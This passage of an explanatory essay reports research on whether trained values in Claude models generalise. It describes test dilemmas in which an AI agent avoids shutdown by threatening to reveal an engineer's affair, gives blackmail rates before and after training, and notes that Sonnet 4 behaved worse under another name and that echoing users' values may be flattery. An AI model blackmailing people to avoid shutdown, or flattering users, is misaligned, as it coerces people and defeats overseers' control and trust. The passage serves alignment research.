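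Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20% of the conversations where the user had expressed a value and Claude supported it, but in only 1.2% of those where Claude strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition is responsiveness or flattery. The conversations in which Claude resisted, about 3% of the total, reveal more about its motives, because a desire for the user's approval is a poor explanation of a refusal that the user plainly did not want. However, training to refuse certain requests could explain the refusal without any broader value. An interpreter can tell from data like these which considerations a model's replies express, how often, and with what sort of user, but she needs experiments to learn which of them the model would act on when they conflict.

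### Do trained values spread?

If a chatbot values honesty, it should be honest even in situations that its training did not cover. If it has only a habit of honesty, like the habit of the man with the chip who turned on radios, it may be honest only in situations that its training covered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, it could avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair.

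Researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas, similar to those in the tests, in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of bad behaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the tests did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits covering a wider range of situations. An interpreter who had seen only the test results would have credited the model with a value when it had learned little more than how to behave in that kind of dilemma.

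Training worked better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave her careful advice, so the AI had nothing to gain or lose. This training matched the best test results with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

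When training on advice changes what a model does as an agent, the hypothesis that it cares about treating people fairly begins to explain more of its behaviour than a list of habits would. But a model that wanted its developers' approval might generalise in the same way. The generalisation was also incomplete. After training on the documents, models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Some of the values seem to belong to the Claude persona, so an interpreter who asks only about Claude may not learn what the model will do under another name.

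To test the chatbot, we could train it to give honest opinions of weak poems and then show it other flawed work, such as an unsound business plan or a proof with a missing step. If it flatters the people who wrote them, it has learned only a rule about poetry.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how their developers intended them to behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on exactly the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents came first. This is a practical counterpart to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, since the same good behaviour was compatible with more than one set of values. Likewise, two chatbots trained on the same honest reviews of poems might give different answers to the author who is about to spend her savings.
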